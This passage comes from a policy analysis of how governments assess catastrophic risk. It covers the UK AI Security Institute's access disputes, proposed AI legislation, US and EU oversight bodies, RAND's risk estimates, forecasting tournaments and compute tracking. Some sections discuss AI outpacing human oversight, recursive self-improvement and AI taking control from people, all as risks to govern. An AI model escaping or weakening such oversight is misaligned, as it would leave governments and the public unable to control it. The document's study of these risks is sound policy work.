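
Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, when it reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them (summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

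The White House then reversed its decision, according to a *Telegraph* story relayed in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, the time between the Politico and *Telegraph* reports. But AISI had lacked Mythos 5.1 since 9 September at the latest, so the gap for that model was at least a month. It is unclear whether AISI ever received it.

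Britain could pass a law requiring companies to give AISI access, with testing as a condition of selling a model in the country. That would give developers a strong reason to comply, but it might not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to British customers. Britain could still threaten to restrict a company's other products, but the company would then have to choose between British law and a request from the White House.

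American officials were already controlling access in other ways. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's access therefore depends on diplomacy as well as legislation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access. It could develop Inspect, its free software for testing models, into an industry standard, help to set requirements for British testing firms, and study ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. This work would keep AISI useful if American companies stopped cooperating, but AISI could not use it to tell ministers what the next unreleased model could do, which is the main reason for having a specialist body.

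### MPs' difficulty in meeting AISI

AISI also came into conflict with Parliament that September. The Business and Trade Committee, a group of MPs who examine government policy on business, had asked in July to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in a letter to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date in the parliamentary recess, when members would be unavailable. Byrne wanted a reply by 15 September and a date when Parliament was sitting.

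This may just have been poor scheduling, since AISI moved to a different part of government the same month the request arrived. But the MPs could do little except keep asking. No statute requires AISI to report to Parliament, and under long-standing government guidance civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers. The law does require the UK Climate Change Committee to report its findings every year, so MPs don't have to negotiate for them.

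Despite the dispute, the committee, by then renamed, called AISI's work "invaluable" in its November report and said that the government must protect and strengthen it.

### The Commons report on legal powers

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) appeared on 18 November. The committee, whose eleven members come from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, concluded that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation therefore does not guarantee that it will see models before release, learn about incidents or secure any action when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including:

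- no legal power to obtain access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- too little control over training and over the use of models inside companies before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or stop a model's deployment
- weak protection for employees who report dangers.

MPs proposed introducing an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and creating a statutory regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to demand independent verification of a company's claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the MPs' report, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, says ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply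 the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

This separation avoids the mixed roles that critics saw in Hallett's proposed emergency body. It may also preserve some of the frankness between AISI and the companies. But a regulator that can halt a release will want AISI's test results, and companies that expect AISI to share those results may treat its scientists like inspectors. Parliament would have to decide which results AISI could keep confidential and which, such as evidence of an immediate danger, it had to pass on.

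The committee was also right to include models in development. A regulator that could act only when a product went on sale would have no control over models that companies use privately for months. Britain could enforce these rules in a London laboratory, but the committee noted that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

By convention, the government replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply would be due by mid-January 2027. The convention does not require ministers to accept or reject each recommendation.

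### AISI's letter and the AI Cabinet Committee

On 29 November, AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing use of AI to develop AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The four-page letter appeared on the government website the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

Burnham read its main conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a further warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

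The concern is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and that research produces better AI. If people leave the process entirely, each AI system builds its successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published with the letter says this could make AI advance faster than anyone can test it or develop protections. AISI acknowledged that progress could also slow. Inc. Russia's summary mentions shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

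Much of the letter's evidence came from the companies' own estimates of how far AI had taken over their research. A government body without AISI's contacts might have waited much longer for these estimates, which supports the case for specialists. But AISI could not compel the companies to provide the figures or let an auditor check them, so the Prime Minister received a warning based partly on what developers had chosen to share.

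Burnham responded by announcing a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can settle policy on behalf of the whole government. He did not name the other members or announce a duty to report to Parliament, and such committees normally meet in private. The committee could ensure that AISI's warnings reach several departments at once, including health and defence. But it depends on the Prime Minister's continued interest, and an earlier government suspended its subcommittee on threats and hazards in 2019.

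The Prime Minister asked companies to be open and offered them AISI's help with testing. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will agree on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement did not specify AISI's share or promise the legal powers that MPs had requested twelve days earlier.

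AISI's letter was public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. With a duty to report such warnings to Parliament, Parliament would have received this one whether or not he wanted it published.

### The American testing centre and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government also created a specialist testing body in 2023, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. The department set it up by administrative decision, without a dedicated Act of Congress. In its early years, it tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

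The Associated Press now calls the American body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV, put the centre's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. The centre has the advantage of being in the same country as most leading developers, but it would struggle to match AISI's range of tests on that budget. It has a director and staff rather than members, and its founding did not require it to report regularly to Congress.

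In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). It is unclear what legal authority the Force has, who else belongs to it, and whether it must report to anyone besides the President. Clayton's appointment is notable because Congress removed the intelligence chiefs from the list of officials in the 2022 Act. He can draw on secret information about foreign AI programmes that emergency managers might never see, but secrecy would make it harder for Congress and outside scientists to check the Force's conclusions.

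The White House's dealings with AISI suggest that the President's office holds most of the US government's power over AI companies. White House officials got more compliance from the companies than AISI could, at least for a time. But a President can use that influence to advance trade or foreign policy as well as safety, and a successor can stop using it.

### American bills for an evaluation office

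Several members of Congress have proposed giving such a body a firmer legal basis. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators, including Mitt Romney, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine whether advanced models could help someone carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The office would have focused on misuse, leaving loss of control over AI largely outside its work. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

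The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would establish a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already employs scientists with security clearances and runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse. Developers would have to take part and give the department the information it requested before they could deploy an advanced system. A company that deployed one unlawfully would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

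The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days of enactment. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so members would have to decide whether it had been useful. This seems better for AI than the ten-year cycle of the 2022 Act, although a yearly report would be better still. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

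### How scientists can alert the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks. It is part of the European Commission, which created it in January 2024 and uses it to enforce the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

A panel of up to 60 independent scientists advises the Office. The Commission selects them for their expertise, and they must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, they can send the Office a formal warning known as a qualified alert. It works as follows:

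1. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal test for a model with "systemic risk", roughly one capable enough to cause widespread harm.
2. The panel sends the AI Office its reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the company.
3. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the member states. It may then demand documents and other information, or test the model itself.
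4. If it finds a serious risk, it may require the company to reduce the danger, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for disobedience is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If several scientists on the panel found that a model on sale in Europe reliably helped users make a nerve agent, they could alert officials who could obtain the model and have it withdrawn. The scientists would not have to persuade the developer to listen or wait for the next edition of a risk register.

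The panel itself cannot enter a laboratory or seize a model. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission may refuse, and it may also decline to act on an alert. Requiring the Commission to publish its reasons for not acting within a month, with any dangerous details removed, would make a well-founded warning harder to ignore.

The AI Act also applies mainly to models placed on the European market. A model used only inside an American laboratory would probably fall outside the Office's reach, and one available only to American customers, such as Mythos 5.1, might too. European officials therefore have better tools than AISI for dealing with models on sale, but they have the same problem with private models.

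### How the specialist bodies compare

The table shows the nine design choices for each of the three bodies that test or supervise AI models. It leaves out the Super Intelligence Force because most of its entries would be unknown.

| Design choice | AISI | US testing centre | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Advanced AI, mainly security risks | AI testing and standards | AI Act, including general-purpose models |
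| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Created inside the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Independence | Ministers control its mandate and budget | Part of the executive branch | Part of the Commission, with an independent scientific panel |
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
| Frequency of reports | No fixed cycle | No known fixed cycle | Panel alerts at any time; review of the AI Act every four years |
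| Recipient | Mainly ministers | Mainly the executive branch | Commission for alerts; European Parliament and member states for reviews |
| Publicity | Largely the government's choice | Largely the government's choice | Public reviews, but protection for trade secrets |
| Power to demand data | None | None of its own known | Documents, information and access to models |
| Duty to respond | None | None known | Commission may act on an alert but need not |

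AISI seems to have the strongest scientific record, and the AI Office has the strongest legal powers. The UK could combine the two by keeping AISI's researchers and giving a separate regulator powers like the European Commission's, which is close to what the Commons committee proposed. It would still have to negotiate with the US government over models that American companies had not released abroad.

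None of the three has a clear duty to supply its findings to an all-hazards assessment. In the United States, the Commerce Secretary's designee takes part in the assessment under the 2022 Act and could present the centre's results, but the next report is seven years away. British ministers could act sooner by requiring AISI to write a short statement for each update of the National Security Risk Assessment, explaining which listed dangers AI had made worse since the previous update and whether loss of control needed its own entry. The departments responsible for pandemics and cyberattacks could then challenge AISI's conclusions and revise their plans.

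## Whether a government can put a probability on catastrophe

The 2022 Act requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, but RAND's assessment did not give a total, and it did not focus on probabilities even for individual risks. If RAND was right to leave out a total, Congress ordered something nobody can supply, and the 2033 report will have the same problem. But RAND may have been too cautious, in which case Congress went without information it could have used.

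### Why RAND did not focus on probabilities

RAND's main objection was a lack of evidence. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. Supervolcanoes have erupted, but rarely and in the distant past. Rapid and extreme climate change depends on poorly understood processes. When data are lacking, analysts can use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists carefully worded questions and combining their answers. RAND expected elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and said it would have low confidence in figures from any source "for the foreseeable future".

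RAND also thought the dangers too unlike each other to compare mainly by probability. Geologists estimate the rate of supereruptions from ancient deposits of rock and ash, while an estimate of nuclear war rests largely on opinions about what leaders will do. If members of Congress saw both as percentages in one list, they might assume that the two were equally solid. Better research will not always help. Astronomers can work out whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, but nobody can discover the true probability that a future president will order a nuclear strike. (RAND calls uncertainty that research can reduce "aleatory" and the rest "epistemic", which is roughly the reverse of normal usage.)

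Instead, RAND described how each danger could unfold, from its causes to its consequences, in what researchers call a storyline. For a nuclear winter, cities must burn, smoke must reach the upper atmosphere, sunlight must dim and harvests must fail. Scientists understand the blast and heat of nuclear weapons well but disagree about how much smoke would rise. A government can learn from this storyline, but not from a percentage, where the doubt lies and that stored food would help if the pessimists turned out to be right.

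These are better reasons to distrust a number than to leave it out. Congress asked for expert estimates, and RAND could have reported published ones while stating that it had little confidence in them. The U.S. Code allows this, because it also requires an explanation of whatever limits the Secretary's ability to assess the total risk.

### How RAND assessed six dangers

RAND's nineteen authors searched for unclassified studies published between January 2013 and September 2023. A separate team covered each danger, and every team worked through the same questions: what causes the danger, how events might develop, what harm would follow, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change within ten years, and what people could do about it. The teams considered four kinds of harm:

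- mortality, in steps from "millions or fewer" deaths to "billions or more"
- ecosystem instability, meaning damage to the natural systems that people depend on
- societal instability, meaning disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, meaning a loss of health, relationships or control over one's life.

RAND looked beyond deaths because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still stop government and the economy from functioning. For the three kinds of harm other than deaths, the framework covers severity, geographic extent and duration. It suits global catastrophes much better than the British scale, whose top band for deaths starts just above 1,000. Its weakest category is human capability, which RAND did not try to define precisely or measure.

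Predicting what would happen after a catastrophe is harder still. History has examples of recovery, so RAND had medium confidence in its understanding of how people recover, but it had low confidence in its understanding of how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilization or extinction. RAND used "low confidence" to mean that its understanding could easily change, and it warned readers not to confuse this with low probability.

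| Danger | Likelihood | Next ten years | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet | 300 metres across: about once in 100,000 years; 3 km across: about once in 10 million years | Constant or decreasing | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Increasing | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
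| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | Increasing | Good near-term forecasts, great uncertainty about tipping points |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Increasing | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases |
| Supervolcano | 6.7 × 10^-5 a year, or about once in 15,000 years | Constant | Clear that supereruptions occur, but an incomplete record |

Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, each of which produced at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. The most recent was in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. A supereruption at Yellowstone could cover most American farmland in ash, and its sulphur could cool the world for up to three years. Erosion and burial often destroy the evidence of past eruptions, so 47 is a minimum, and even the best-documented dangers have uncertain rates.

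A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions through its aftermath. RAND still thought extinction unlikely, and it did not need the probability of war to reach that view. It considered an attack with fifty roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs on every city of at least 10 million people. In the worst case, the fires would send less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with 750 million to 2,500 million tonnes from the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs. Under a less pessimistic assumption about how much soot rises, the total would be less than 10 million tonnes. Alan Robock, who studies nuclear winter, thinks that civilization would not survive a severe one but that the species probably would. Planners can use a worst-case limit like RAND's even if they don't know how likely war is.

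RAND expected 2°C of warming to be catastrophic in some regions but not worldwide. It found that travel and cheaper biotechnology make outbreaks more likely, while better vaccines and detection make them easier to control. It listed pandemic risk as increasing but said the size of the overall change was unclear.

RAND concluded that, in general, global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. It blamed new technology, weak international governance, stalled human development and the way one disaster can make another more likely. This conclusion depends on unstated judgements about size. The risk from asteroids may be falling while the risk from nuclear war rises, so anyone who says the total is rising must think the nuclear change is larger. That is easy to believe, but the claim will be hard to check in the next assessment because RAND gave no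 total for comparison.

### What RAND concluded about AI

Like the Federation of American Scientists, RAND treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, either through misuse or because a system acts in ways its makers did not intend. For example, a military system could wrongly report an incoming missile attack and lead a president to retaliate. RAND called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning experts cannot agree even on which model of the future to use.

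RAND was more definite about the possibility that AI might take control away from people. It saw "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within 30 years, though it called the likelihood over a century unknowable. A lack of evidence about a new technology is a weak reason to think it is safe, especially when RAND found so little research of any kind. But a hurried member of Congress could easily take the 30-year finding to mean that the risk is close to zero.

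RAND's judgement also became outdated quickly. RAND ran its literature searches in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. AISI has since warned the British Prime Minister that AI could improve faster than people's ability to control it, though AISI did not give a probability either. An American official who relied on RAND's view until 2033 would be using ten-year-old evidence about the fastest-changing danger on the list.

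RAND reported surveys from 2016 and 2022 in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. It also reported a similar survey from 2019, in which the figure was 2 per cent. Nobody can convert these answers into the 30-year estimate that Congress wanted, because "long-run" has no end date.

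### Working out a combined figure

A calculation with a few of RAND's figures shows why the total probability of catastrophe is hard to give. If a danger has the same probability p every year, the chance that it strikes at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. RAND puts the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10^-5, which gives a chance of about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. The chance of being hit by an asteroid 3 kilometres across in the same period is about 0.0003 per cent.

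RAND's high estimate for nuclear war is 80 per cent in a century, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. At a constant annual rate, the chance of avoiding it for 30 years is 0.2^0.3, or about 62 per cent, so the chance of war in that period is about 38 per cent. The low estimate is close to zero. The combined chance of the three dangers over 30 years is therefore between 0.2 and 38 per cent.

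Almost all of that range comes from nuclear war, the least certain of the three. If supereruptions were ten times as common as RAND's figure implies, the top of the range would rise only from 38 to about 40 per cent. If the high estimate for nuclear war were 40 per cent a century instead of 80, the top would fall to about 14 per cent. Even decades of research on volcanoes might not make the total noticeably more precise.

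The 38 per cent figure is itself doubtful. RAND does not give a source for its estimate of "greater than 80%". The calculation also spreads that estimate over 100 years, though 24 years of the century had already passed without a nuclear war when RAND published it. If the estimate applied only to the remaining 76 years, the chance over 30 years would be about 47 per cent. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because leaders can change the risk of war within days.

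A nuclear war would not necessarily be a global catastrophe. RAND describes conceivable nuclear wars, fought in space or in a small area, that would directly kill few people. An assessor therefore has to estimate both the chance of nuclear war and the chance that such a war would be severe enough to count as a global catastrophe. The total risk estimate would still leave out engineered pandemics and AI, for which RAND gives no 30-year figure.

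Combining the probabilities of different dangers also requires an assumption about how the dangers are connected. Suppose two dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if the two catastrophes always occur together, though the result would then be worse. RAND expected real dangers to interact, since a terrible pandemic could raise the risk of war, but it did not try to measure how much.

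### The case for giving numbers anyway

Officials compare dangers every time they set a budget, whether or not they write down probabilities, and rough numbers can be enough. Suppose a £1 billion programme would cut by a tenth the risk of a catastrophe that killed 6.9 million people in Britain. If the risk were 1 per cent, the programme would save 6,900 lives on average, at about £145,000 each. British transport planners will spend roughly £2 million to prevent one death, so by that standard the programme would be well worth funding. It would still be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1 per cent, when each life would cost £1.45 million, but not at 0.01 per cent. To justify the programme, ministers need good reason to think that the risk is above about 0.07 per cent, but they do not need the exact probability.

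Putting numbers on a risk also makes disagreements visible. Two experts can both call a danger "serious" when one means a 1 per cent chance and the other means 20 per cent. Once they write the figures down, they can start to find out why they differ.

Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to spot. RAND's table of nuclear estimates gives the philosopher Toby Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe by 2120 as 0.01 per cent. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put it at about 1 in 1,000, ten times higher. Readers could not have noticed the difference if both works had called the risk "very unlikely".

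Another advantage of numerical forecasts is that people can score them. One common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, then squares the gap between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 10 per cent chance to an event that happened would score 0.81, and one who gave it 90 per cent would score 0.01.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes hardly works for catastrophes. If 30 years pass without one, a forecaster who said 1 per cent will score slightly better than one who said 5 per cent, but nobody will know which was right. Researchers can only test forecasters on related events that happen sooner, and hope that skill at predicting those carries over to catastrophes.

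### What happened when forecasters tried

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues described it the next year in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The 169 participants were 80 experts, 32 of them specialists in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They worked in stages:

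1. Each participant made forecasts and explained them alone.
2. Experts discussed their forecasts in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams, whose members tried to persuade each other and could change their forecasts.
4. Each team read another team's reasoning, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. They could not wait until 2100 to judge the long-term forecasts, so they also rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gave them a reason to take distant questions seriously, though it may also have rewarded conventional answers.

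The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts. The expert forecasts for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
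| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Assuming a constant annual rate, the median forecasts imply a chance of catastrophe from any cause over 30 years of about 4 per cent for superforecasters and 8 per cent for experts. RAND cited the tournament when discussing nuclear war, so it could have given Congress these totals with suitable warnings. They look far more precise than a range of 0.2 to 38 per cent, though this is partly because a median doesn't show the extreme answers within each group.

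The tournament also shows how much the definition of the outcome matters. Martin Hellman, a mathematician whom RAND cites, put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, or about 25 per cent between 2022 and 2050. The tournament's experts gave a 3.4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Both estimates could be right if about one large nuclear war in seven killed that many people. The experts may also have thought war less likely than Hellman did.

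The experts and superforecasters argued about AI for months, but few changed their minds. The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters', while their probability of a nuclear catastrophe was twice as high. This supports RAND's view that eliciting probabilities works less well for new dangers. RAND also noted that many of the experts had studied existential risk, and people who choose that work may have been unusually worried to begin with.

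When the institute checked some of the shorter-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2022 the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent.

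The experts were therefore less wrong about AI's abilities, but this does not prove that they are right about extinction. The institute found no clear link between how accurately participants answered short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected from AI. A government would be unwise to adopt the more accurate group's extinction estimate on this basis. It would have better grounds for assuming that AI could advance much faster than either group expected.

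### Ranges, bands, scenarios and stated confidence

Governments that distrust a single figure can report a risk in other ways, such as a range. A range is enough for a spending decision if every figure in it leads to the same choice. In the £1 billion example, ministers could approve the programme on a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent. With a range of 0.01 to 1 per cent, they could not be sure the programme was worth funding and might pay for more research first. RAND's range for nuclear war this century is too wide to settle most spending decisions.

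Ordered bands suit the earlier decision of where to look first. They would have to separate very small risks from extremely small ones, which the British likelihood bands do not. If each band were ten times as high as the one below it, a supereruption and the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid would be two or three bands apart. Such bands also allow for a good deal of disagreement. For example, the tournament's forecasts of 2 and 12 per cent for an AI catastrophe would fall in neighbouring bands.

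Emergency planners have the most use for scenarios, because nobody can work out from a percentage how much food to store. RAND recommends testing plans against many scenarios and choosing plans that work in most of them, rather than the ideal plan for one. A food reserve could help after a nuclear war, a supereruption or a large asteroid impact, but a spacecraft built to deflect asteroids would have little other use. Officials can therefore agree on the reserve even if they disagree about which disaster is most likely. Scenarios are much less useful for deciding whether to spend money on the reserve or on hospitals, and a vivid scenario can make an unlikely disaster seem likely.

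Knowing how confident assessors are in their estimates helps a government choose between acting now and learning more. RAND compared the dangers by the quality of the evidence and by how far their effects would spread. For dangers with good evidence and regional effects, such as small asteroids, it thought the United States could start planning with existing methods. For AI and deliberate pandemics, it recommended research and plans that officials could adjust as they learned. Ministers might treat "low confidence" as a reason to wait, so assessors should also say how bad the outcome could be if the worrying estimates were correct.

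In the next American report, the Secretary of Homeland Security could combine all four by giving a range for the total risk over 30 years, putting each danger in a band, stating how confident the experts are, and attaching scenarios for FEMA to use in its plans. Publishing each expert's short-term forecasts as well would let the 2043 report score them. Congress could help by amending the Act to accept a range for the combined estimate and to require a written reason for any danger the estimate omits.

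## The case for tracking AI compute

Some researchers want governments to use compute as an indicator of AI risk because experts can agree on how many chips are in a building even when they disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. They argue that compute indicates danger indirectly, since developers generally need more of it to build more capable models, which can do more harm. They also argue that officials can often see the compute arriving before anyone has a model to test.

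### Where the idea came from

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, complained that governments tracked inflation and traffic but not AI. Officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which the two thought too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI's abilities and effects continuously, which would also help officials notice what expert panels ought to examine.

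Whittlestone and Clark's plan tracked many things, including research papers, test scores, biased products and harmful incidents, and it used compute mainly for early warning. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found that language models improve predictably with scale, with each tenfold increase in training compute cutting a model's error in predicting text by about a tenth. Whittlestone and Clark cited this work and reasoned that if a government knew where developers were using large amounts of compute, it would know who was likely to produce the next highly capable system. Officials can't tell from Kaplan's result which abilities a larger model will have, so they would still need to test it.

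Whittlestone and Clark expected to work out compute from published papers, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. That was realistic when leading developers usually published the size of their models, but many have since stopped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

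Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, offered a way to watch developers who publish little. The nineteen authors, five of them at OpenAI, compared compute with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large building with heavy power and cooling equipment. They cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the relevant size existed in 2023.
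- It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works, but there is no good unit for the talent of a research team.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

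A body that monitors AI without restricting it needs compute to be detectable and quantifiable. Excludability matters more to a government that wants to deny someone access to compute. The concentrated supply chain makes chips easier to count, because a few companies sell most of the world's supply.

Nvidia's sales alone would not be enough to track AI compute. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics chips above 90 per cent, but that market leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) included those chips and found that Nvidia accounted for just over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. TSMC still made almost every leading AI chip, so its output would be a better starting point.

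Sastry and colleagues also explained why governments should not wait for a model's release. A copy of a finished model needs relatively little hardware to run, and a thief could take it anywhere. Training needs a large cluster of chips, so a government is most likely to notice a powerful model while the developer is still building it. A model could also be dangerous before release, because a company that uses it internally may give it access to private code.

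The paper acknowledged that a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside are doing. It also listed better algorithms and small specialised models among the reasons for caution.

Two of them have since helped assemble the evidence. Konstantin Pilz led *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey intended to help policymakers track who owns the largest machines and what resources those machines need. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the United Nations panel that produced the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence for important decisions but may get it too late to use. It doesn't recommend tracking compute, because its mandate excludes prescribing policy. But compute figures would ease the dilemma if officials could get them before a model existed.

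### What a government could count

A government could track at least six quantities, and a rise in each would suggest a different danger.

| Quantity | When a change would appear | What a rise might signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed chips and data-centre power | During construction, up to two years ahead | Larger training runs, or many more copies of models at work |
| Compute of the largest training run | During or after training, often before release | A model with abilities that no earlier model had |
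| Number of runs above a given size | During or after training | More developers who could make a serious mistake or lose a model to thieves |
| Inference compute | While people use the models | Greater dependence on AI, more opportunity for misuse, or more reasoning on each problem |
| Compute spent on automated AI research | While a company works in private | AI speeding up its own development |
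| Each country's share | Usually over several years | A change in which governments can supervise AI, or a race between them |

The size of the largest AI training run and the number of large runs can change separately, so an office that tracked only the largest run could miss a rise in risk. Suppose the largest run stayed the same size for a year while the number of companies able to match it rose from three to twelve. If each company had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious accident that year, the chance of at least one accident would rise from about 6 per cent to about 22 per cent.

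A worldwide count of chips has a similar gap, because leading developers don't use most of them. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media. If leading developers took over those chips, they could train much larger models without the world total rising. An office would therefore want figures for each developer. OpenAI has published some, reporting that the power capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

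Compute used for automated AI research would be the most direct measure of the feedback loop that AISI described to the Prime Minister. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to a summary by Globaia, METR guessed that AI's help to researchers explained about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. METR was very unsure of the figure, which covers only one company. But if it is roughly right, officials who watched only training runs would have missed an important change. There seems to be no public data series on research compute, and to produce one, companies would have to separate this compute from what they use to serve customers.

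### Estimating the compute behind a model

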